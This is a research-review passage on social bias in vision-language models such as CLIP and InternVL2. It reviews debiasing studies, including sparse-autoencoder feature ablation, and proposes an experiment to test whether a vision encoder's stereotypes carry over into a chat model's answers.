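*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) debiases the image and text sides of models separately. In CLIP, debiasing the vision encoder alone eliminated the measured gender gap in one test, while debiasing the text encoder alone left a gap of 0.05. The paper identifies the text side as the main source of bias in Google's PaliGemma 2, which writes text. If that is typical of models that write text, comparing their vision encoders would reveal only part of their bias.

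An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, edited a model's internal representations instead of retraining it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, most of which are zero. They then looked for features active for at least 90% of the examples from one group but not for other groups, and switched off the most active one for each group.

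In one version of CLIP, doing this to the image encoder cut gender MaxSkew for occupation words from 0.335 to 0.215 but left it almost unchanged for activities. In the chat model InternVL2, it cut by 40% to 50% the share of questions on which "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women.

This shows that altering internal features can change a chat model's answers, but not that the encoder's stereotypes caused those answers. Switching off gender features makes it harder for the rest of the system to tell women from men. If the language model had stereotypes of its own, it would then be less able to apply them, and its answers would become more equal even if the encoder had never linked "nurse" to women.

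One case suggests that an association in a model may carry over to a later system. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP linked white people more closely than others to being American. A question-answering model that used CLIP's image encoder identified 97% of white people as American, but only 3% of Asian people. Both models associated being American with being white, but the question-answering model's language component could also have contributed to its bias.

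### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would change the encoder's associations without changing its ability to recognise gender. Researchers could use Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' balancing method to prepare several versions of the same training data, with the link between women and "nurse" ranging from absent to very strong, and train several encoders on each version. They would need to check that all the encoders distinguished women from men equally well.

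The researchers would then connect each encoder to the same language model, give every combined model the same further training, and ask the resulting models about photographs that differ only in the person's gender. If stronger associations in the encoder led to larger gaps in the answers, the association would have transferred. Around 30 encoders should be enough to detect a moderate effect, and fewer might be enough because the researchers would control how widely the associations varied.

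The experiment should also include a text-only test, in which the language model is given the phrase "a woman in scrubs" instead of an image. This would show how much of the stereotype was already in the language model before the vision encoder was attached. A further set of models should continue training the vision encoder, since freezing it, as Ramos and colleagues did, is only one way to build a chat model.

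A first test that needs fewer resources could use Ramos and colleagues' ten models and compare them word by word. For each of So-B-IT's 161 gender-neutral occupation words, researchers could check whether the CLIP models that link the word most strongly to women produce chat models that do the same. The words would not be independent, but so many comparisons could reveal a pattern that one overall score per model would miss.
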